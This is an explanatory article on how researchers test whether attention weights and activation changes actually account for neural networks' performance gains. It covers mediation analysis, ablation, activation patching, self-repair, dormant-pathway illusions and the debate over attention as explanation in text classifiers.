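# Whether attention weights and activation changes explain model performance gains

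## Attention weights, feature maps and what it means to explain an improvement

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the constants in that calculation, to improve the outputs. The calculation also produces many intermediate numbers for every input, and researchers can read all of them. When one version of a network scores higher than another, researchers often look for the reason in these numbers.

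Researchers trying to explain performance gains look mostly at two kinds of intermediate number, activations and attention weights. An activation is the numerical response of a unit or layer to an input. An attention weight is a share, between 0 and 1, that specifies how much one position in a network draws on another. A typical explanation holds that the better version of a network makes fewer mistakes because it puts more attention weight on the relevant words or responds more strongly to the relevant visual features. That may be right, but the visible change may also have only accompanied some other change that improved the network, or it may account for only a small part of the improvement. Telling these cases apart requires knowing where the numbers occur in the calculation.

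### Feature maps and the readout layer

Convolutional networks became the standard design for image tasks after 2012, when one of them, AlexNet, far exceeded earlier results at sorting photographs into a thousand categories. These networks scan an image with filters, which are small grids of learned numbers, often three by three. At each location, the network multiplies each number in the filter by the brightness beneath it and adds up the products to get the filter's response. For example, a three-by-three filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right responds to vertical edges. Its response is 0 on an evenly lit patch and 30 on a patch with brightness 0 on the left and 10 on the right. A feature map is the grid of responses that one filter gives across the image.

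A layer has as many feature maps as filters. The network then sets negative responses to zero and, in a step called max-pooling, keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) describes how several rounds of this lead to fully connected layers, ending in a readout layer with one unit per category. Each readout unit computes a weighted sum of the activity in the layer below, and the network outputs the category with the highest score.

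Some convolutional networks contain attention modules, which multiply activity by a factor. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, distinguishes spatial attention, which scales a location by the same factor in every feature map, from feature attention, which scales a whole feature map. Papers on such modules also call the factors attention weights, though they need not sum to 1.

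### Attention in transformers

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Attention is the step that moves information from one token to another. From every token's vector the network computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d as the length of a query or key, the operation is

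$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product QKᵀ holds a matching score for every pair of query and key. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Dividing the scores by √d brings the variance back to 1, which helps avoid very large scores that would make the softmax's gradients tiny and slow training. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides by the total for that query, so each query's weights are positive and sum to 1.

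Suppose a network reads "not so good", and consider the query of the third token. All numbers here are invented, with d = 4.

| Token | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (−2, 0) |
| so | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 1) |
| good | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 0) |

The output is the weighted sum of the values, (−0.84, 0.09). If training raises the first product from 4 to 8, the weight on "not" rises from 0.665 to 0.936 and the output becomes (−1.78, 0.02). The same shift in attention would not have changed the output if the three values had been identical.

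One set of queries, keys and values makes up an attention head, and all the weights of a head on a given input are its attention pattern. The original transformer ran eight heads side by side in each layer. Each head adds its output to what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream, the running vector that belongs to each token. After the heads comes a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that processes each token separately and adds its own result. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with layer normalisation (a rescaling step) left out, layer ℓ computes

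$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The final vector is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added. The unembedding matrix, the transformer's readout layer, then turns this sum into one score per possible next token. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which a token's score is the sum of contributions from the starting vector and the heads.

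Elhage and colleagues observe that where an attention head takes information from is separable from what information it takes. The queries and keys determine the first, and the value and output matrices determine the second. Training can improve a model through the values, the MLPs or the readout without changing any attention pattern. The patterns are just the easiest part to inspect. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned, as a side benefit, that attention might make models more interpretable, and they printed examples of patterns that seemed to follow sentence structure. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) attribute the appeal of attention weights to their form, an explicit map from token to token that resembles human reading. They class such maps as correlational evidence, useful for suggesting hypotheses.

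### Three questions about a model

"Why did the model do that?" can mean at least three things: why the model gave this output for this input, why it can do the task at all, or why one version scores higher than another.

Interpretability research has methods for the first two. Barez and colleagues describe one line of work that traces how internal features combine to produce the answer to a single query, and another that looks for the smallest set of components sufficient for a capability. The second counts as successful if those components recover the model's performance on a whole dataset of relevant queries. Neither result is enough to establish why a score went up.

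Suppose version A of a model answers 70 percent of questions correctly and version B answers 76 percent. A researcher removes the same attention head from both, and their scores fall to 40 and 46 percent. The head is important to both versions' performance and helps explain many of their individual answers. But it doesn't explain the improvement, because version B still scores six points higher without it.

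A performance improvement is a difference in score between two conditions, so an explanation has to name something else that differs between them and show that it produces the higher score. What else differs depends on the experiment. If a researcher multiplies some of the feature maps in a trained image network, every parameter stays fixed and the multiplication is the only change. If a researcher adds an attention module and retrains the network, the module brings extra parameters and all the existing ones change too. Fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on new data, can alter the entire network. Explanations by attention or activation are most tempting in this last case, where there are the most differences that could explain the gain.

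### From an internal change to a score

An internal change has to pass through several steps to improve a benchmark score, and its effect can disappear at any of them. The change alters some activity, later layers transform that activity, and the readout turns the result into scores for the possible answers. The decision is correct if the margin, the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest competitor, is positive. The benchmark score is the tally of correct decisions.

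A change in activation can disappear before it reaches the readout. In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system model*, Lindsay and Miller (2018) scaled the feature maps of an image network according to how strongly each preferred a chosen stimulus, then recorded activity in later layers. The imposed pattern faded through those layers because boosting the maps that prefer a stimulus in one layer does not necessarily boost the maps that prefer it in the next.

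A change in activation can also reach the readout without changing the margin. For example, a model might score a photograph of a dog 4.1 for dog, 3.8 for wolf and 0.5 for cat, a margin of 0.3. One of its feature maps responds to fur and feeds the dog and wolf units with equal strength. Tripling that map's activity might raise both scores by 2, to 6.1 and 5.8. This would be a dramatic change in a feature plainly related to dogs, but the margin would still be 0.3.

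Finally, the margin can move without changing a decision. Return to the head that reads "not so good" and suppose that it sits in the last layer of a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. Suppose too that the readout turns the first number of its output, with the sign reversed, into support for "negative". The shift of attention towards "not" then adds 0.94 to the margin of every negative review with the same pattern. The rest of the model contributes a different amount for each review:

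| Review | Rest of the model | Margin before | Margin after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.34 | 1.28 | right, stays right |
| 2 | −1.2 | −0.36 | 0.58 | wrong, becomes right |
| 3 | −3.0 | −2.16 | −1.22 | wrong, stays wrong |

The attention change is identical in all three rows, but the decision flips in only one. How much such a change improves accuracy depends on how many inputs lie just below zero, which the attention pattern does not show.

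Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much these last steps weaken the correlation between a model's score on each question and the amount of computation used to train it. They tested five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer, but for only 40 percent when that probability was expressed relative to the listed alternatives. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the correlation further. This happens because the probability of a particular wrong answer fluctuates as models grow, and the model's choice depends on it. The study tracked training computation rather than an internal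 measure such as an attention weight, but any internal change has to pass through the same steps to affect accuracy.

How important a unit appears also depends on the score used. Earlier experiments had found that a unit's selectivity for one category is a poor guide to its importance for overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) again removed single units, but measured accuracy for each category separately. It found that highly selective units were crucial for recognising specific categories, and that overall accuracy had largely hidden the effect of removing them.

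### Sensitivity and criterion

Some tasks ask for a yes or a no, for example whether a picture contains a dog. There a network can score more hits in two quite different ways. It can separate pictures with dogs from pictures without them more cleanly, or it can answer yes more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, keeps the two apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the quantities. The hit rate H is the share of yes answers when the target is present, the false-alarm rate F the share of yes answers when it is absent. Sensitivity is

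$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the detector cannot tell targets from non-targets. The criterion is the level of evidence above which the answer is yes. Its usual measure, c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, is positive for a detector that leans towards no and negative for one that leans towards yes.

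Here are three invented versions of a dog detector, tested on equal numbers of pictures with and without dogs:

| Version | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.07 | 71.5% | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.77 | 0.23 | 77.0% | 1.48 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.50 | 71.5% | 1.48 | −0.74 |

From A to C, the hit rate nearly doubles while accuracy and sensitivity stay the same. The change from A to B is easier to misread, because accuracy rises by 5.5 points even though the detector discriminates no better than before. Lowering the readout threshold would have had the same effect. It would therefore be wrong to explain the gain by saying that stronger dog features help the network tell dogs from other things.

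Lindsay and Miller saw much the same thing in their image network. As they strengthened the multiplication, false alarms eventually rose so far that overall performance fell. Sensitivity and criterion can also change separately in living visual systems. *Single trial neuronal activity dynamics of attentional intensity in monkey visual area V4* cites recordings in which the activity of neurons in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, changed with the animal's sensitivity but not with its criterion, while activity in the prefrontal cortex changed with either.

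Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence is normally distributed both with and without the target, and the two distributions have the same spread. Researchers can't observe this evidence directly in human subjects, but in a network it is a number in the readout layer, so they can check its distribution or compare hits with false alarms at every threshold.

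### Why correlation with accuracy is weak evidence

Suppose someone saves a model at ten points during training and finds that the attention weight on relevant words rises with accuracy. This is unsurprising, because almost any quantity that changes steadily in one direction will correlate with a score that does too. Over the same period, training has also changed the values, the MLPs and the readout to reduce errors. Comparing many finished models has a similar weakness, since the better ones may also be larger or have been trained on more data.

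Researchers have tested whether the selectivity of single units matters for performance. Units that respond to only one category look like the working parts of a classifier, and much effort had gone into finding them. Removing such units from trained networks gave conflicting results. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that removal can only show whether selectivity matters in a network that already has it, not whether a network needs to learn it. They therefore added a selectivity term to the training loss so that they could reduce selectivity while the network learned. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that selectivity was largely unnecessary and that some networks performed better with less of it.

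Selectivity for a category had shown no correlation, or a negative one, with how well networks generalise. But Leavitt and Morcos mention a 2018 study by Ukita in which networks with more selectivity for the orientation of lines generalised better, and in which removing strongly orientation-selective units did more damage than removing weakly selective ones. The correlation alone could mean that networks use this selectivity or that it merely accompanies better training. The removal results favour the view that networks use it. Ablation (removing a component), activation patching (swapping in values from another run) and their placebo controls supply this kind of evidence.

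## Causal tests for an internal explanation of an improvement

Suppose that further training raises a model's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, and that its attention shifts towards the relevant words at the same time. To learn how much of the improvement comes from the shift, a researcher has to run combinations that training never produced, such as the old model with the new attention. A full test has six steps:

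1. Check the intervention. Read the internal quantity while the altered model runs, and confirm that it took the intended value.
2. Introduce the change alone, by giving the old model the new attention. This tests sufficiency.
3. Remove the change from the improved model, by giving it back the old attention. This tests necessity.
4. Run a placebo control, an intervention of the same size and form that lacks the property said to matter. Here that means attention that is just as concentrated but falls on random words.
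5. Vary the dose, from no change up to the full change that training produced.
6. Test rival causes, such as extra parameters, longer training or a lower threshold for answering yes.

These are invented results for the accuracy comparisons:

| Rest of the network | Attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 70 |
| Old | New | 76 |
| Improved | Old | 72 |
| Improved | New | 80 |
| Old | Random, equally sharp | 75 |

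### Mediation analysis

Mediation analysis, a method from the statistics of cause and effect, divides the ten points between the attention and everything else. Write Y(a, M) for accuracy, where a is 0 for the old network and 1 for the improved one, and M is the attention it runs with, M₀ for old and M₁ for new. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{total effect} &= Y(1,M_1)-Y(0,M_0) = 80-70 = 10\\ \text{indirect effect} &= Y(0,M_1)-Y(0,M_0) = 76-70 = 6\\ \text{direct effect} &= Y(1,M_0)-Y(0,M_0) = 72-70 = 2\end{aligned}$$

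The indirect effect is the part of the gain that passes through the mediator, here the attention. The direct effect is the part that training achieves without the change in attention. Together they account for 8 points, and the remaining 2 are the interaction, which appears only when both changes are present. For example, the new attention might deliver information that only the improved MLPs can use.

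Because of the interaction, adding the new attention and removing it give different estimates of its effect. Adding it to the old model gains 6 points, while removing it from the improved model loses 8. The recovered fraction, the share of the improvement that appears when only the internal change is introduced, is 6 of 10 points, or 60 percent. A paper that reported only the removal would attribute 80 percent of the improvement to attention. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which experiment produced each one.

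Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They illustrate it with a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. The aspirin also affects their health, so the drug acts both directly and through the aspirin. In their experiments, the treatment was an edit to a prompt, and the mediators were neurons or attention heads inside GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured the effect of the edit as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

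To isolate the effect of attention, researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They replaced "she" with "he", recorded the model's attention weights, and then ran the original sentence with those weights. They compared the probabilities of two continuations, one fitting the nurse and one the farmer. In the smallest standard GPT-2 model, changing the weights in 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing them in all 144.

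Interaction was small for attention heads but very large for neurons. The heads' direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which is not guaranteed in a nonlinear network. But when Vig and colleagues changed neurons one at a time, the effects summed to only 4.0, less than 4 percent of the 112.3 they got by changing all the neurons together.

Their experiments compare two inputs to one model, whereas explaining an improvement requires comparing two models on the same inputs. The change being tested is therefore training instead of an edit to the input. The formulas stay the same, but the old network now has to run with attention weights or activations that another network computed.

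### Placebo, dose and rival causes

In the worked example, random attention brings the old model to 75, so only one of the six points in the indirect effect depends on where the model attends. The other five may come from sharpness, since a head that concentrates on a few tokens passes on their values with less averaging. Attending to the right words would therefore explain only a tenth of the improvement, although the recovered fraction was 60 percent.

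A placebo has to match the real intervention in everything except the property under test. Shuffling the new weights among the tokens preserves their sharpness exactly, and the shuffle should apply to the same heads and layers. But a placebo can also harm performance. If random attention had lowered the old model's score from 70 to 65, the 11-point gap between that score and the 76 reached with the new attention would overstate the benefit of location. The new attention would still have added only 6 points, and the other 5 would measure the harm done by attending to the wrong words.

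*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets a related standard for research into whether models' accounts of their own decisions draw on what drove those decisions. It distinguishes four properties of an internal variable: being present, receiving credit from an attribution method, changing the output when disturbed, and being used by the model. None of these implies the next. For example, if a component matters to fluent text in general, disturbing it would affect any output. The paper therefore recommends controls matched to the particular variable, because checking only whether something changed cannot rule out such a general effect.

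The size of an intervention on attention is easy to control, because the mixture (1 − α)M₀ + αM₁ still sums to 1 for every query as α runs from 0 to 1. Activations have no such upper limit. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied feature values by as much as 15. If fine-tuning strengthened a feature by 10 percent, the relevant test is to multiply its original value by 1.1. An effect at 15 shows that the feature can influence the output, but the 10 percent increase may still have contributed nothing to the improvement.

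The 2 points of direct effect are the combined effect of all the rival causes. Separating these causes requires more versions of the model, such as one trained for the same number of extra steps on unrelated data. For a yes-or-no task, the researcher can also adjust the improved model's decision threshold until it outputs yes as often as the old model did.

### Ablation

Much of the evidence on removing and replacing components comes from a single task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John going to a store and then stops at "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs once. They scored the model by its logit difference, the correct name's raw score (logit) minus the other name's, which averaged 3.56.

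The simplest way to remove a head is zero ablation, which sets its output to 0. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant and zero is an arbitrary substitute. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set. Averaging over sentences of the original kind would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task, so they averaged over sentences with three different names.

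Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. The substitute is therefore a value the component can produce, but it carries information from the other input. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew substitutes from 15 other prompts. On average, these brought the removed layer's contribution close to zero, but single draws varied widely, so checking the intervention includes averaging over many draws.

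All these methods remove both a head's attention pattern and the values it carries. A narrower ablation keeps the values and spreads the attention weights evenly over the current token and those before it. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses this ablation to test whether particular heads help language models recover from corrupted inputs.

Ablating a component, such as an attention head, tests whether the trained model depends on it. The old model may depend on it equally, so to explain an improvement, the natural choice is to replace the component's value with the one from the old model rather than with zero or an average.

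### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard form, which takes three runs of the same model. The clean run completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. The corrupted run completes "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted one with a single component's activation taken from the clean run. If LD is the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", the share of the clean behaviour that the patch restores is

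$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

With invented values of 4 for the clean run, −2 for the corrupted run and 1 for the patched run, the result is 3/6, or 0.5. The recovered fraction of an improvement has the same form, except that the old model replaces the corrupted run and the improved model replaces the clean run.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the two directions of patching are different tests, treating a clean value patched into a corrupted run as a test of sufficiency and a corrupted value patched into a clean run as a test of necessity. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring one doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting one is enough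 to lose it.

The choice of score also affects which heads a patching test detects. GPT-2 small has two heads that reduce its preference for the correct name, and Zhang and Nanda detected only one of them when they scored patches by probability. The corrupted run had already reduced the correct name's probability to 0.03 on average, so a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

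Patching between models means taking a value from the improved model and inserting it into the old one on the same input. For activations, this works only if both networks encode information along the same directions. The directions may be similar enough in a fine-tuned model and its starting point, but they generally aren't in networks trained from different random starting points. Attention weights are easier to transfer because they describe how a head divides its attention among tokens, though both models must split the text into the same tokens and the researcher has to match up their heads.

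How much a patching result can explain depends on where the patch is applied. Copying the final vector of every token into the old model would recover the whole improvement, because those vectors contain the effects of every earlier change. An attention pattern carries less information, but the improved network still used all its improved layers to compute it for that input. In the worked example, the old model gains 6 points from a pattern that it could not have produced. This result measures how much the pattern helps once supplied, but it does not show which parameter changes produced the pattern.

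### Retraining with a component frozen

A researcher can also repeat the training while holding one component at its old state, to test whether a model needs to change that component to learn the task. If the model from the worked example reaches 79 percent when retrained with its old attention imposed throughout, the shift in attention was almost unnecessary, because other parts could have learned to do the same work. Yet the model that did shift its attention still loses 8 points when a researcher restores the old attention. Ablation and patching test only the network that training happened to produce, whereas retraining shows what other networks it could have produced. Leavitt and Morcos relied on this difference when they reduced selectivity during training instead of deleting selective units afterwards.

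Freezing the query and key matrices does not freeze the attention pattern, because the vectors that enter those matrices change as earlier layers learn, and the matching scores change with them. To test the pattern, the experimenter has to impose the old attention weights on every input during training. This run and the ordinary run it is compared with need the same data and number of steps, and each should be repeated with several random seeds, since two ordinary training runs can easily differ by a point.

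### Components that compensate

Removing a component can have little effect even when the intact model depends on it. In GPT-2 small, the three heads that most strongly favour the right answer are "name mover" heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads, which had contributed little in the intact model, took over the copying.

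Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the compensation by comparing two quantities. One is the change in the head's direct contribution, meaning what its output adds to the right token's score through the readout alone. The other is the change in the actual score:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Across a million tokens of ordinary text, many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Self-repair sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

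When McGrath and colleagues removed middle attention layers from a language model with 7 billion parameters, compensation by other layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Part of this compensation came from later attention layers that contributed more, and the rest came from MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading answer but did so less once the removal had weakened that answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the compensation in GPT-2 small to a similar effect in two heads that normally suppress the copied name. Wang and colleagues had suspected that compensation results from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off and so rewards spare capacity, but the 7-billion-parameter model compensated despite being trained without dropout.

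Some of the self-repair is a side effect of the ablation. Before the readout, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M, a small model, and looked at the tokens where that head mattered most. They found this amplification on 91 percent of those tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. They roughly estimate that it explains up to 30 percent of self-repair.

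If other heads compensate when the improved model gets its old attention back, the 8-point loss in the necessity test understates what the new attention contributes in the intact model. Measuring direct contributions as well, or holding later components at their normal values during the ablation, would reveal the difference.

### Activations the model never produces

The opposite error arises when an intervention puts the network into a state that no real input would cause. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the sentences about Mary and John. One swapped the names, which produced another ordinary sentence, and the other added random noise to the vector of the repeated name. On clean sentences, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After the swap, they behaved the same way with the names' roles exchanged. Under noise, the weights were 0.26 for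 the right name and 0.21 for the wrong one, so the heads attended to the two names almost equally.

This changed how important other components appeared. The name movers depend on four earlier heads that steer their attention away from the repeated name. Restoring the clean values of those four heads brought back the whole logit difference after a name swap (a score of 1.04 on the scale from 0 to 1), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise made the heads appear about half as important because it had also broken the mechanism that receives their signal.

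Patching can also produce an unnatural state by combining natural values. In a geometric example from Grant and colleagues, a network's activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both on the disc's edge, gives the patched activation (r, r). This point is r√2 from the origin, outside anything the network produces for that class. The change is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it triggers computation that doesn't occur in normal runs. Which of the two applies depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

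Experiments that combine parts of two models have the same problem. The improved network never trained with the old attention patterns, so part of the 8-point loss could come from the mismatch itself. Testing the improved network with other unfamiliar patterns, equally different from its own, would indicate how much accuracy it loses from any mismatch.

### Dormant pathways

Researchers often want to patch something smaller than a whole component, such as the single direction in activation space that encodes a feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a patch can succeed through a route that the model does not use. Their toy network has one input x, three hidden units and the output

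$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

Only the third unit carries the signal from input to output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second is connected to the output but dormant, since it is always 0. Patching from an input of 3 into a run with an input of 1, along the direction that points equally towards the first two units, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1) and the output from 1 to 3. This is the output for an input of 3, so the patch works perfectly even though it leaves the third unit unchanged. The difference between the inputs along the patched direction comes from the disconnected unit, but the patch also activates the dormant unit, which changes the output.

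Makelov and colleagues then found a case in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to learn a direction that changes the output as intended when patched. It found a direction in the eighth MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the two names. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7 percent, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8 percent, slightly favouring the right name. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, patching it reduced the logit difference by only 13.5 percent.

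These two comparisons, with the whole component and with the connected part alone, are practical tests for the illusion. A direction found in the residual stream passed the second test, because its effect fell only from 140.7 percent to 127.5 percent when the connected part was used alone. Its result on the first test was less clear. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that this direction also had a larger effect than the whole state, which gave 123.6 percent. A search that rewards large effects will tend to find directions that exaggerate them.

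Researchers disagree about how much this matters. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. The toy network partly supports that reply, because the split into disconnected, dormant and active units depends on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues show that after a rotation of the hidden layer, the supposedly illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal. But they answer that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

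In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to measure whether patches depend on such pathways. Without a patch, the pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off during a patch shows whether the patch depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", most of the successful patches found by distributed alignment search went through planted pathways. The share was between 81 and 100 percent in the cases where the pathway pushed individual units out of their normal range. Two common measures of a patched activation's distance from natural ones failed to detect these cases, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

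In a better check, Liu and Chen held each unit in the later layers within the range it shows on normal inputs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check scored at least 0.82 when the pathway used abnormal values of single units, but was much less reliable when only the combination of values was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful patches depended on units outside their normal range. The figure reached about 30 percent for one task in an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, but the researchers had barred that search from using the direction that carries the genuine signal. Dormant pathways therefore seem to be a risk mainly with optimised patches, and less so when copying a whole attention pattern or layer.

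### Identifiability and statistical controls

Even the results of flawless interventions may fit more than one explanation. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out from its rivals. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that reproduced 87 percent of the model's logit difference when they ablated all the other heads. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came at least as close to the full model's logit difference. But when the researchers searched for the further ablations that would best expose differences, both circuits behaved very differently from the full model. More generally, Barez and colleagues observe that an analysis can find a genuine causal pathway and still leave open whether it is sufficient or one of several.

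*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain scan that appeared to show activity in a dead fish because the analysis lacked a statistical correction. It reports that many incompatible circuits can reproduce the same behaviour without containing anything superfluous. In one example, a symmetry of the model swaps two minimal explanations, so neither can be preferred for being simpler. The paper calls for uncertainty estimates and null baselines, which show what a method finds when there is nothing to find. Vig and colleagues had included such a baseline. On the prompts about professions, a GPT-2 small with random weights showed a total effect of 0.12, compared with 112 for the trained model.

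*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes asking first whether different methods arrive at equivalent features, which is easier to establish than whether any of them has found the true ones. *Position* (2026) recommends that every paper with a causal claim name the assumptions that support it, stress-test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. Two such assumptions in the worked example are that the old network handles imported attention as it handles its own, and that the random pattern differs from the new one only in where it directs attention.

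Screening many components can also produce false positives. One MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would flag about 150 of them even if none had any effect. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) recommends methods for testing many hypotheses at once when researchers search thousands of neurons. The review also suggests a counterpart to R², the share of variance that a regression explains, because the field has no agreed way to judge whether an explanation is complete.

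Sampling error matters most for small differences, such as the one-point gap between the new attention and the random attention. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the model gets 55 right only with the new attention and 45 right only with the random attention. If the two patterns were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. A larger benchmark would reduce that uncertainty, and testing many random patterns instead of one would show how much the score varies among them.

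## Attention weights in text classifiers

Before transformers became standard, a typical text classifier had three parts. An encoder, usually a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, produced a vector $h_t$ for each word. An attention layer gave each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and a readout with parameters θ turned the weighted sum of the vectors into a prediction:

$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

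Here σ converts the readout's score into a probability. Such a model has only one attention pattern per text, so researchers could display it over the text as a heatmap, which they often presented as showing the reasons for a prediction. In 2019, three papers tested whether this interpretation was justified. Most of the dispute was about individual predictions, but one experiment measured how much accuracy these models gain from attention.

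### Different attention, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains predictions, words with high weights should also matter by other measures, and different attention weights should produce different predictions. They tested both expectations on ten English-language datasets, including film reviews and hospital records.

For the first test, they also measured each word's importance by its gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input, and by its leave-one-out score, which is how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They compared the resulting rankings with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. With recurrent encoders, the average τ between attention and gradients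 was between 0.34 and 0.49 on six of the seven two-class tasks. On the seventh, distinguishing posts about baseball from posts about hockey, it was only 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other.

With an encoder that processes each word separately, the same figures rose to between 0.60 and 0.79. This is probably because a recurrent encoder mixes information from the surrounding words into every vector. A high weight at the position of "waste" therefore applies to everything the encoder has stored there, which may include much of the sentence.

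Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth for importance either, and that how strongly attention should correlate with them is subjective. Their second test, which needs no other measure of importance, kept the trained encoder and readout and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. Many predictions hardly changed, even for texts where a single word had held most of the attention. Then, for each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value.

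In one negative film review, the model's attention put heavy weight on "waste", and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The search found an attention pattern that put heavy weight on "was" instead and produced the same probability. Jain and Wallace measured the distance between patterns with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical patterns to 0.69 for patterns with no overlap. For many texts, the search found a pattern whose distance from the original was close to the maximum.

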